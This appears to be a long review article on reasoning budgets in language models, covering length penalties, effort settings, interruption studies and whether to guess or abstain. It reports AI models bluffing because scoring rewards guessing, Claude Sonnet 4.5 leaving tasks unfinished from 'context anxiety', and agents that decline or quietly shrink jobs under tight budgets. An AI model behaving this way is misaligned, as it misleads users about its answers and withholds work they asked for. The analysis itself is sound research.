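During training, these intermediate scores also help identify which part of the trace was useful. If the answers were wrong at 2,000 tokens and right at 4,000, the tokens in between probably made the difference. "Budget relative" in the title refers to how the method compares later scores partly with the trace's own earlier ones and partly with other attempts at the same problem.

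| Training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy over 32 budgets up to 8,000 tokens | Accuracy with 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| New method, scoring the trace only at 8,000 | 44.9% | 52.7% |
| New method, scoring the trace at all four points | 46.0% | 52.5% |

Across five sets of maths problems and the range of budgets, Qi and colleagues' method averaged three points higher than standard training. A version that didn't score the trace at several stopping points still averaged about two points higher. That version kept the practice in writing answers from unfinished traces and the improved comparison between scores. The extra stopping points added about one point.

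Training this way took under 10% more computing time than standard training. But the answers in these experiments had at most 128 tokens, which is enough for a number and a line of explanation. Scoring a long report at four points would take much more computing time, and few reports have an answer that software can mark right or wrong.

### Should every token cost the same?

Many methods shorten reasoning by penalizing the model equally for every token. Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, call this a "flat tax". Deleting 50 tokens of repetition reduces the penalty as much as deleting 50 tokens of necessary algebra, so the model may drop steps it needs. The same penalty can also be too high for a hard problem and too low for an easy one.

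They propose penalizing information instead. A second, frozen language model estimates the probability *p* of each token in the trace, without access to the question. The penalty for each token is −log *p*, so a token with a probability of 50% adds 0.69 and one with a probability of 1% adds 4.6. The total score is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a small multiple of the trace's total penalty. If the second model assigned every token the same probability, every token would add the same penalty and the method would become an ordinary length penalty.

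It isn't obvious that this should work, because the scheme penalizes predictable filler lightly and a surprising but essential step heavily. The argument for it is that essential steps make a right answer more likely, which makes up for their penalty, while filler adds to the total penalty without improving the answer. The scheme also heavily penalizes copying out the question, because the second model can't see the question and so can't predict its words.

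The best evidence is a comparison at nearly equal lengths. With a penalty that varied by token, Massoli and colleagues got 49.9% accuracy from a 1.5-billion-parameter model using an average of 5,113 tokens, compared with 46.0% and 5,224 tokens when every token had the same penalty. A second model gained 1.6 points. Signs of redundancy per 1,000 tokens fell by 39% and 50%. Training was about 6% slower with the largest model used to set the penalties. The method depends on a good enough model to set them, because a weak one gives every token a similar penalty. The method also doesn't let a user request a particular budget.

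A flat length penalty can do much more damage if it applies regardless of answer quality. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this in a model that writes queries for a recommendation system. At first the penalty seemed to work well, cutting the typical trace to six tokens while the score for query quality reached 72.8%. As training continued, the share of responses with any written reasoning fell from 72% to 0.2%. Quality dropped to 64.8%, slightly lower than before training, and serious failures rose to 10.5%.

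Other developers still penalize length but adjust the penalty to the problem's difficulty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) reduces the penalty for correct answers to hard problems, estimating difficulty from the share of attempts that succeed. Attempts cut off at the cap always receive the full penalty, which removes any incentive to run up to it.

The threshold at which a length penalty begins also matters. *StartLux-Decision* (2026), a paper on training models to make decisions, reports that a 512-token threshold roughly halved the length of the reasoning but lowered one accuracy measure to 52.9%, from 61.7% with no penalty. Without a penalty, however, about a third of traces failed to finish within 4,096 tokens. With a 3,072-token threshold, about a tenth failed to finish, and the developers chose that threshold for the released models.

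### How effort levels are trained

A price per token can also produce the effort settings that companies offer to developers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains how DeepSeek trained one. Each prompt states an effort number from 1 to 100, and the price of reasoning falls exponentially as the number rises. The length penalty is

−min(*C*, *k*(*b*) × *y*/*N*), with *k*(*b*) = *k*₀ × exp(−(*b* − *b*₀)/*τ*),

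where *b* is the effort number, *y* is the number of reasoning tokens and *N* is a reference length. *C* is the largest deduction allowed, *k*₀ is the price at the lowest trained effort *b*₀, and *τ* controls how quickly the price falls. If *τ* were 25, for instance, raising the effort from 50 to 75 would cut the price per token by 63%. Training compares attempts only with others at the same effort level, so a high-effort attempt doesn't lose out to a low-effort one merely for being longer.

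DeepSeek uses the method for both single answers and agents. Its public service offers three levels, "low" (50), "high" (75) and "max" (100). The model learns the penalty per token at each level and uses it to determine how many tokens are worth writing, much like the stopping rule in the section on good behaviour.

### What these rewards leave out

A model trained in these ways may finish on time more often, but will it admit when it hasn't finished? Suppose it uses exactly its budget of 2,000 tokens and then responds in one of three ways.

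| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I ran out of room before solving this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Aggarwal and Welleck, exact length | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Aggarwal and Welleck, upper limit | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wen and colleagues | 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 or 0.3, depending on the format check |

Admitting that it has not solved the problem never scores a model more than a wrong answer would. A guess might be right, so guessing scores higher on average. This problem also affects training without budgets.

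The model gains nothing from adding a caveat to a right answer either. If it uses 20 tokens to say that it had no time to check the result, L1-Max's score falls by only 0.006 at the penalty rate used above, but nothing offsets the loss. DeepSeek's length penalty counts only reasoning tokens, so a caveat in the answer itself would not be penalized.

*StartLux-Decision* comes closer to rewarding candour, because some of its training also scores how well the model's confidence matches its results. One version uses the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A model that is 90% confident and wrong loses 0.81, while one that is 60% confident and wrong loses 0.36. A model that has had little time to think therefore scores better by lowering its confidence, if it really is less accurate. With the 512-token threshold, this training improved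 the match between confidence and results but reduced accuracy on one test. However, a user can't tell from a lower probability that the model stopped early or which checks it skipped.

A developer could more directly reward a model for saying that its reasoning was cut off. The training software knows when it has forced a trace to end, so it could give a small bonus if the answer mentions the interruption, and deduct the same amount if the model claims one that didn't happen. The bonus would have to be smaller than the reward for finishing, or the model might use up its budget on purpose. This would be much harder for a model that ends its own trace with checks undone, because a grader would have to read the trace to find what was missing.

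## What goes wrong when a model is hurried or believes it is running out?

The training methods above either tell the model its budget at the start or cut off its reasoning at chosen points during training. In ordinary use, the pressure to finish often arrives partway through a task, when a user gets tired of waiting or an agent's context window fills up. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) studied this by interrupting reasoning models mid-trace. Some models kept reasoning after being told to stop, while others stopped almost at once when they were only asked to hurry.

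### How the interruptions worked

The researchers first let each model solve each problem without interruption. They then cut the trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, inserted a message, and let the model continue. The main models were Qwen3-8B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and Mistral's Magistral Small 1.2. The models worked on school maths, MATH-500, the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-OSS took more than six minutes on average to solve a programming problem, so a user could plausibly interrupt it.

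A hard stop closes the trace with the end-of-thinking marker, as budget forcing does. In a stricter version, the software also starts the answer by opening an answer box or code block, which the model must fill in immediately.

To speed the model up, the software adds two sentences to the reasoning trace in the model's own voice. They say that the user wants an answer as soon as possible and that the model will finish its reasoning promptly. The trace stays open, so the model still controls how much longer it reasons.

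Accuracy after a hard stop was generally higher the later the cut came, so the models showed close to anytime behaviour. This is evidence against the claim by Su and colleagues that incomplete reasoning actively misleads models, but it doesn't refute the claim, because the earliest cut was at 10% and no empty trace was tested for comparison.

A hard stop lowered the three main models' accuracy mainly on AIME problems with medium-length traces, which the models could solve if they had enough time. It made almost no difference on the problems with the shortest traces. It also made little difference on those with the longest traces, because the models often got them wrong anyway.

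Wu and colleagues also let Qwen3-8B finish its paragraph before stopping it on maths problems, and the results followed the same pattern. NVIDIA's practice of letting a model finish its sentence may therefore matter less than it seems, at least for maths.

### Reasoning leakage

Forcing the models to stop thinking early on the harder problems often made the final answer longer, in some cases ten times as long as after full thinking. The models had moved their reasoning into the answer, which Wu and colleagues call "reasoning leakage". NVIDIA had seen the same behavior in Nemotron Nano 2 and trained the model to stop doing it.

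The stricter stop shortened the answers to maths problems but also made them less accurate, so the leaked reasoning had probably been helping. The stricter stop had little effect on programming problems, because the models kept reasoning in code comments, which are notes in a program that the computer ignores.

One program in the paper has to find the roads in a network whose closure would lengthen the shortest route. The code starts normally and then turns into a very long run of comments, in which the model tries the sample inputs, revises its reasoning, and twice writes that it is stuck. The rule it finally uses has two equivalent conditions, so the program would wrongly select a road even when an equally short route avoids it.

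Leakage makes an early stop save less than it appears to. Suppose a model would normally think for 10,000 tokens and answer in 500. Stopping it after 3,000 thinking tokens seems to save 7,000. But if the answer grows to 5,000 tokens, the total is 8,000 instead of 10,500, and the saving is only 2,500. Wu and colleagues point out that the usual charts of accuracy against thinking tokens miss this because they rest on the assumption that answers are short and roughly constant in length.

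Leftover reasoning in the answer also undermines keeping a reserve for it. A reserve of 1,500 tokens is enough for a normal 500-token answer, but not for one that contains 4,500 tokens of leftover reasoning. The output cap would probably cut that answer off before it reached a conclusion.

The smallest model tested, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards. In one example, Chris is 4, Ben is "two times older" than Chris, and Caroline is "three times older" than Ben. Forced to answer at once, the model gave Caroline's age as 12 in its boxed answer. It then worked through the problem step by step and boxed a second answer of 24, which was correct.

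### Panic

Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS generally wrote less when asked to speed up, while Magistral hardly changed. On the easier maths problems this cost almost no accuracy. On AIME and the programming problems, accuracy fell by up to 30%, mainly because of what Wu and colleagues call "panic". They count a model as panicking if it closes its trace after using less than 1% of the room left in its context window. (The name describes a pattern in the output, not a feeling.)

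GPT-OSS-20B did this most among the three main models, especially when the request came early.

| Point in the trace when the request came | Panic on AIME | Panic on programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

If a model has 100,000 tokens left, one percent is 1,000 tokens, which is enough for several more steps of a calculation. The definition could therefore include some models that wrapped up sensibly. That doesn't seem to have happened often, because halving the threshold barely changed the AIME figures. The researchers also judged 50 cases by hand and agreed with the rule in 90% of them.

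In one of their examples, GPT-OSS was working on a lottery problem from the 2024 AIME. It had already found that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and was confirming this by a second method when the request arrived. It wrote one more sentence, saying that it had everything it needed, and closed the trace. In its answer, it divided 1/210 by 115/210 and got 1/105 instead of 1/115, so it had finished the hard work and made its mistake in the final division. The answer is neatly set out under headings, and nothing in it shows that the model rushed.

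Larger models don't necessarily handle the request better. GPT-OSS-120B panicked in 52.8% of cases, compared with 30.7% for the 20-billion-parameter version. A DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters shortened its reasoning more readily than one with 8 billion, but its AIME accuracy fell substantially when the request came early. Three sizes of Qwen3 showed no clear trend.

A plausible explanation is that some larger models follow instructions more literally. The inserted text commits the model to answering "without delay" but doesn't specify how many tokens or minutes are left, so a model that stops at once is arguably doing as it was told. If so, the request is partly at fault, and a user who can wait two more minutes should say that instead of telling the model to hurry. Wu and colleagues didn't test a request with a specific token or time limit, so we don't know how much it would help.

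Asking a model to hurry when it has nearly finished can also backfire. When the request came 90% of the way through the trace, models sometimes wrote more than they would have without it, because they spent tokens discussing it. A user who can't see the trace won't know that the model is almost done.

Getting a model to reason briefly doesn't solve either problem. The researchers tried Chain of Draft, a prompting method that asks for short notes instead of full sentences, on Qwen3-8B. With a hard stop at 30%, answers to programming problems were still more than six times their normal length. When the model was asked to speed up at the same point, its panic rate on AIME was 13.1%, compared with 3.8% for ordinary reasoning.

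In separate tests, Wu and colleagues corrected the details of a problem while the model was thinking. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late, often because the model doubted the correction.

All these tests used single questions, with one interruption each and no tools, so they don't show how an agent would react. They also used mostly open models, because companies don't let outsiders edit the traces of closed ones. To test a closed model, the researchers turned off GPT-5.4-Mini's hidden reasoning and had it write its thinking in a labelled part of its reply. It showed both leakage and panic, but the model was much less capable this way than with its normal reasoning.

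### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and "context anxiety"

The best-known evidence about agents comes from *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), which describes how Cognition had to rebuild its coding agent, Devin, when it switched to Anthropic's newly released model. The model cut its work short because it believed it was running out of room, even though nobody had asked it to hurry.

As Sonnet 4.5's context window filled, it began to summarise its progress and settled on fixes more quickly, which Cognition found useful up to a point. But it also took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it believed the window was nearly full, even if it had plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

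This result is strange because Anthropic had given Sonnet 4.5 a running count of its context window so that it wouldn't stop early. Cognition doesn't say whether the model was misreading the count or making its own estimate. Either way, a user who reads that an agent has 12,400 tokens left will probably believe it, even though such a precise figure can be wrong.

Cognition first tried to override the behaviour with firm instructions at the start of the prompt, and when those weren't enough, it repeated them at the end. It had more success when it turned on a version of the model with a one-million-token context window but capped use at 200,000 tokens. An agent that had used 150,000 tokens then appeared to have 850,000 left instead of 50,000, and Cognition reports that the model behaved normally.

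Sonnet 4.5 also wrote many notes to itself, often without being asked, and wrote more as its context window filled up. Cognition hoped these notes could replace some of its own software for preserving an agent's memory, but they weren't complete enough. The model sometimes paraphrased the task and lost important details, and when Cognition's agent, Devin, relied on the notes alone, it performed worse and had gaps in its knowledge. Sometimes the agent spent more tokens on summaries than on the problem.

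The weak notes make stopping early more harmful. An agent that stops too soon but leaves a full record wastes some of its budget, and another agent can continue the job. But if the record omits one of the user's requirements, the next agent has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Cognition doesn't say how often any of this happened, and its account covers one model in one product. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, suggested that the same habit could lead a model to skip steps in legal review or financial modelling, but gave no examples. However, Anthropic acknowledged the behaviour in its advice to developers at the time, saying that Claude might "naturally try to wrap up work" as it approached the limit.

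### Do later models still do this?

In an engineering post about its agents that build whole applications, Anthropic reports that compaction wasn't enough to keep Sonnet 4.5 working well on long tasks. Compaction shortens the history but leaves the same agent in the same conversation, and the agent could still wrap up early. The engineers instead cleared the window completely and started a new agent with a written handover. This worked, but it made the software more complicated and each run slower and more expensive.

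The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, "largely removed that behavior", so they dropped the resets and went back to compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes slightly further, saying that the behaviour was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". A fix for one model's behaviour can become needless overhead in the next generation, so developers should test such fixes again whenever they change models.

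According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, this 2026 model still, though rarely, suggests starting a new session, offers to summarise and hand over, or trims its own work in very long sessions. This happens most often when the harness shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens.

Newer models can also stop too soon for reasons unrelated to tokens. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that the model sometimes describes its next step instead of taking it, or asks permission for something the user has already requested. Most of the advice is about stops like these, though one suggested instruction tells the model not to stop because the session is long. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still lists finishing long tasks as a point to watch with Fable 5.2, and early stopping with Haiku 5.5.

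A developer who sees an agent stop early therefore shouldn't assume that a countdown caused it. Running the same jobs without the countdown is a simple way to check. If the agent still stops at the same point, something else is causing it.

### When the budget really is too small

Sonnet 4.5 often underestimated how many tokens it had left, but in other cases the budget really is too small. Anthropic warns that if a task budget is clearly insufficient, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding task that would take hours, Claude may decline the task, drastically reduce its scope, or stop early with a partial result.

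Anthropic tells developers who see unexpected refusals to raise the budget before changing anything else. To choose a budget, they can run a sample of typical jobs without one and record how many tokens each uses. Anthropic suggests starting with a budget that would cover about 99% of those jobs, then testing higher and lower ones.

Whether an agent should refuse a task it can't finish depends on how useful a partial job would be. An agent with 20,000 tokens shouldn't start moving thousands of customer records to a new database, because splitting them between two systems may be worse than leaving them in the old one. But an agent shouldn't refuse the security audit of 40 files just because its budget is 100,000 tokens instead of 500,000. It could use 72,000 tokens to check four of the login and payment files and keep 20,000 for its report, and the user would still learn something valuable.

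Shrinking the job is harder to judge, because the agent may be right about the budget and wrong about what the user wants. Anthropic suggests telling Fable 5.1 that it has to deliver the whole task and that "scaling it down is the user's call, not yours". If one part is blocked, the model should complete the others and say exactly what it left out. That is a good rule when someone is available to decide. If nobody will reply until morning and the whole job won't fit in the budget, the agent should do the part the user would most likely want and open its report by saying that it reduced the job. Narrowing the task without telling the user is a failure even if the agent picked the right part.

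Unused tokens aren't enough to show that an agent stopped too early. Suppose the audit agent has 25,000 tokens left, another file takes 18,000 and the report takes 20,000. It should stop auditing and write the report, even though about 5,000 tokens will be left over. An agent that stops with 300,000 left and says it is running low has made a mistake. The developer can't always tell good planning from a false belief about the budget by looking at the totals, and so needs to know the agent's reasons for stopping.

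It would help if an agent that declines or shortens a job stated how many tokens it thinks the work needs and how many it thinks it has left. The developer could then check the claim in a few seconds. Sonnet 4.5 was wrong about how many tokens it had left. The models that Lin and colleagues tested usually underestimated how many tokens the work needed, so if such a model says that a job won't fit, it may well be right.

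A tight budget can also lower the quality of the work an agent does finish. Anthropic notes that Claude naturally thinks less as a task budget runs down, because thinking counts against the budget. In a long audit, the last files would probably get less thought than the first, and the list of completed files wouldn't show the difference. This is another reason to start with the riskiest files.

### Should the model see its budget?

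Cognition's experience suggests that a model may work better if its limit is hidden. Anthropic similarly advises developers using Fable 5 not to show the model how much of its context window is left if they can avoid it. If the harness has to show the count, Anthropic advises them to reassure the model that it has ample room and shouldn't stop or summarise because of the count.

But a model that isn't told its limit can't plan for it, which is probably why Avilla's research agent had written nothing when it reached its spending cap. Anthropic itself recommends disclosing one limit, because at its two highest effort levels, Fable 5.1 may draft most of a long document in its reasoning and then write it out again as the answer. To prevent this, Anthropic suggests telling the model its actual output cap and that if it reaches the cap, the person will receive a cut-off response and have to start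 over. Anthropic says this makes the model's thinking much shorter on text and code requests.

These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because an output cap ends the response, whereas an agent can carry on after compaction. A model can mistake a countdown to compaction for a countdown to the end of the job, and wrap up when it could have kept working.

Developers should generally tell the model about any limit that will actually end its work, early enough for it to plan. These limits include output caps on long answers, spending caps, step limits, and the context window if the harness can't continue once the window is full. Developers should also show the model any task budget, because even though the agent can overrun it, they set it to have the agent finish within it.

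If the software will extend the limit, the developer can explain that instead of giving a token count. For example, a sample prompt in Anthropic's general guide tells Claude that the harness will compact the context automatically, so it shouldn't stop early, and that it should save its progress before this happens. This gives the model an accurate reason to continue and prompts it to write down what compaction might lose.

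Overstating the budget is riskier. Cognition's trick was safe only because its own software could take over at 200,000 tokens. A harness that stopped there would cut off the agent mid-task when it still appeared to have 800,000 tokens left, leaving no handover note and perhaps half-edited files. Anthropic's suggested reassurance, "You have ample context remaining", has the same weakness. It is good advice if it is true, but a developer who pastes it into every prompt will sometimes tell a model with 3,000 tokens left to carry on.

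A false budget can also mislead the user. Suppose the audit agent tells its user that it has plenty of tokens left for the remaining 15 files, and the user goes home expecting a full report. If the harness stops the agent ten minutes later, the agent has misled the user without being dishonest, because the developer gave it the wrong number.

Understating the budget to create a safety margin is less dangerous, but it leaves work undone. If the real limit is 500,000 tokens and the developer tells the agent 400,000, the audit loses about five files at 18,000 tokens each. The developer could instead give the true figure and tell the agent to keep 20,000 tokens for its report, which protects the most important part of the work and reserves only a fifth as many tokens.

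For some jobs, it may be best to hide the token count at first and give one clear notice near the end. That could suit an agent looking for a single bug, since it can't plan its token use file by file and a constant countdown may distract it. Given what Wu and colleagues found, the notice should state how many tokens are left and what to do with them, for example "30,000 tokens left: stop testing new ideas and write up what you have found". Neither Cognition nor Anthropic reports success rates for the same agent with its budget shown, hidden and overstated, so developers will have to compare them to learn which works best.

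## Should it guess, give a partial answer or say that it does not know?

When a model is nearly out of tokens and hasn't finished checking its answer, it can state the answer anyway, say that it doesn't know, or give a partial answer that it can justify. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do.

### When is a guess worth making?

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

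*p* − (1 − *p*) × *c*.

This is above zero, and so better than silence, only if

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

| Cost of a wrong answer (*c*) | Answer if the chance of being right is above | Expected score for a guess with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |

The rule is much older than language models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits it to a 1970 paper by Chow.

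If a wrong answer scores the same as no answer, guessing never lowers a model's score, and it raises the score on average if the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a large part of why models bluff. They compare models to students who write something plausible in an exam because a blank earns no marks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark every response right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

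Kalai and colleagues analysed the scoring but did not train models under different scoring rules, so they show that the incentive to bluff exists but not how much bluffing it causes. The training rewards described earlier create the same incentive.

Their remedy is to put the threshold in the question. A test might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

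A penalty for mistakes can also justify saving a few tokens for "I don't know". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scoring rule and counts truncated answers as errors. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15, a wrong or truncated one loses 0.85, and "IDK" scores zero.

### Do models follow the rule?

Telling models the penalty for a wrong answer has had little effect on whether they answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer would lose them from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but the models still answered almost every question. Explicitly telling them to base the decision on their confidence made almost no difference.

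The researchers then asked each model for its confidence and had software apply the rule. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised every model's average score at the higher penalties. But every score was still negative, and a model that refused every question would have scored zero. The models' stated confidence was much too high for the rule to work well. Gemini 3 Flash was 89% confident on average, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points.

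Models can also seem cautious when they are responding to the prompt's wording rather than the odds of being right. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions with a stated threshold of 75%. When the prompt limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the share of abstentions rose from 20% to 91%. With that wording in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. Moon also reports that in a 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' work, four leading models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had refused every question.

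When a model isn't given a confidence threshold, it uses its own. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) puts this at about 39% for Google's Gemma 27B. By the rule above, that threshold would be right if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 0.63 points, which is far too small a penalty for a drug dose or a structural calculation.

### Confidence in unfinished reasoning

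Applying the rule requires a trustworthy estimate of *p*, whether the model or the software does it. A model near its limit has to base that estimate on unfinished reasoning.

In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) tested how thinking time affects this estimate. They gave the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME to two open models with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek's R1-32B and Muennighoff and colleagues' s1. They used budget forcing to hold each trace to a set length, from 500 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 100. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the digits of its answer, and rejected any answer whose confidence was below a threshold of 0%, 50% or 95%.

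With no confidence threshold, accuracy rose with the budget. With a 95% threshold, the models answered few problems at small budgets but were very accurate on those. With more thinking they answered more problems, and their accuracy on the answered ones sometimes fell. That can still be an improvement, because in most settings a model that answers 15 problems and gets 13 right is more useful than one that answers 5 and gets them all right. R1's average confidence in its correct answers also rose with more thinking, so the extra tokens helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

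Jurayj and colleagues then scored the models with a penalty of 0, 1 ("Jeopardy Odds", after the quiz show) or 20 points for each wrong answer. With no penalty, the two models did about equally well. At Jeopardy Odds, the 95% threshold greatly improved both models' scores, and R1 did much better than s1 at larger budgets, a difference that an ordinary accuracy score would not have shown.

If the models' confidence were accurate, the right threshold at Jeopardy Odds would be 50%. The researchers don't claim that 95% is the best choice, and 30 problems are too few to tell whether it is. Confidence is also unusually easy to measure on AIME, because each answer is a three-digit number whose probability software can read off directly, while a long report has no comparable short answer.

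Other studies give reasons to distrust a model that sounds sure partway through. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) describes a trace in which the model wrongly proposed 1, then 1997, then 998 with 91% confidence. Its method stops the model only after the same answer has come up at several steps. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that traces in which a model commits to an answer early tend to contain more flaws. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks were 77% confident on average, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. Their average confidence had dropped to 65% by the end, which was still much too high.

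It isn't clear whether longer reasoning generally makes a model's confidence more accurate. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues that it helps up to a point and then makes models overconfident, but its evidence comes mostly from a small Llama model whose results varied widely between runs.

Reaching the limit is evidence that the model's answer is wrong. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) found that wrong traces tend to be much longer than right ones, and only 31.8% of the truncated responses in Nie and colleagues' test were right. At that rate, if a right answer earns one point, a guess is worthwhile only if a wrong answer loses less than about 0.47 points. A model that was 90% sure of its answer before it was cut off should therefore usually lower its estimate.

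Software can better estimate the chance that an answer is right by sampling several answers. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) describes cutting a trace at several points, adding an instruction to conclude, and sampling eight answers each time. It is more reassuring if six of the eight agree than if all eight differ. But the samples can share the same mistake, so six out of eight doesn't mean a 75% chance of being right.

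To turn such a signal into a probability, a developer needs questions with known answers. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose an acceptable error rate, then uses a sample of solved problems to set two thresholds. The model stops and answers when its confidence passes the upper threshold, and gives up if its confidence doesn't rise fast enough to stay above the lower one. With a sample of 50 AIME problems and a correction for the small sample size, errors on new problems stayed below the chosen rate. Without the correction, many runs exceeded it. The lower threshold was less reliable when the new problems needed longer reasoning than the sample. Moon found a similar weakness with factual questions. A threshold set on one collection of questions did worse on another collection than giving the model the option to answer "I abstain". The sample therefore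 has to resemble the questions the model will get.

The benefit of giving up depends heavily on how bad a mistake would be. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to estimate, at every token, the chance that the final answer would be right, and stopped the model when that estimate fell below the value of giving up. They tested this on two small, older models with competition maths problems. Their results imply the following scores per 100 problems.

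| Model and policy | Right | Wrong | Score if *c* = 0 | Score if *c* = 1 | Score if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, answers everything | 16 | 84 | 16 | −68 | −236 |
| Phi-3, gives up on 90 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 2.8 | −4.4 |
| Qwen2.5, answers everything | 43 | 57 | 43 | −14 | −128 |
| Qwen2.5, gives up on 90 | 9.1 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 8.2 | 6.4 |

Abstaining this often would reduce Qwen2.5's score on an ordinary test by almost four-fifths. But if the test deducts as much for a mistake as it awards for a right answer, abstaining this often turns the model's score from negative to positive. If a mistake deducts 3 points, Phi-3 would still score higher by declining every question.

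### Partial answers

A model can often give a partial answer. Kalai and colleagues give "Sometime in autumn" as an alternative to a bluffed "September 30". A vaguer answer is worth less but is more likely to be right. Suppose the correct date earns 1 point, the correct season earns 0.3, and a wrong answer loses 3. If the model has a 60% chance of getting the date right and a 95% chance of getting the season right, the expected score is −0.6 for the date and 0.135 for the season. Saying nothing scores 0, so the season is the best choice.

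Sometimes the model can give a bound. If it has worked out that a shelf will hold at least 200 kg, that answers the question for someone who wants to store 150 kg but not for someone who wants to store 250 kg. The reader may mistake the bound for an estimate, so "at least 200 kg, possibly much more" is safer than "about 200 kg".

A method without the final number is useful to a reader who can carry it out, such as an engineer with the right software, but it is a poor reply to someone who only wanted the number. It can also mislead if the model didn't finish working through it, because the difficulty may be in a step the model didn't reach. The model should therefore say how far it got.

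If the problem splits into cases, the model can report the ones it has settled. An answer to a tax question that covers employees but not the self-employed is complete for an employee. But readers may assume that a partial result also holds for the remaining cases. For example, *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, but not for 40. A model that stopped at 39 could truthfully say that the pattern held in every case it checked, and most readers would wrongly conclude that it always holds.

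Marking an answer as unchecked can lower how sure the model needs to be before giving it. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer that the user relies on loses 9, and saying "I don't know" scores 0. The model should then be 90% sure before stating an answer without a caveat. If the label leads the user to check, a wrong answer might lose only 1 point, and a right one might gain 0.9 because checking takes time. With the label, the model needs to be only about 53% sure.

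Labelling an answer as uncertain works only if the reader sees the label and can check the answer. A program that extracts the number will drop the label, and a patient usually can't verify a drug dose. Labels also lose their value if the model puts one on everything. "I get 412 by one method but had no room to confirm it by a second" is much more useful than a general warning that the answer may contain errors.

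### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Partial answers get no credit if the grader accepts only complete ones. This was one issue in a dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple paper that tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size.

The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini and have since been superseded, had to list every move, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain number of disks. Near that point, the models also began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they mostly had plenty left. Shojaee and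 colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test had confused reasoning with typing. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) In another user's attempt to reproduce the result, a model had written "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A grader that checks only for a full list would mark that as a failure to solve the puzzle. Lawsen also estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens, which gives these totals:

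| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The Claude and DeepSeek models had at most 64,000 tokens, so they couldn't have listed the moves for 13 disks or more. A limit of 100,000 tokens, which Lawsen considers, would be enough for 13 disks but not 14. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admits to running few trials. Lawsen also points out that some of the paper's River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat, had no solution.

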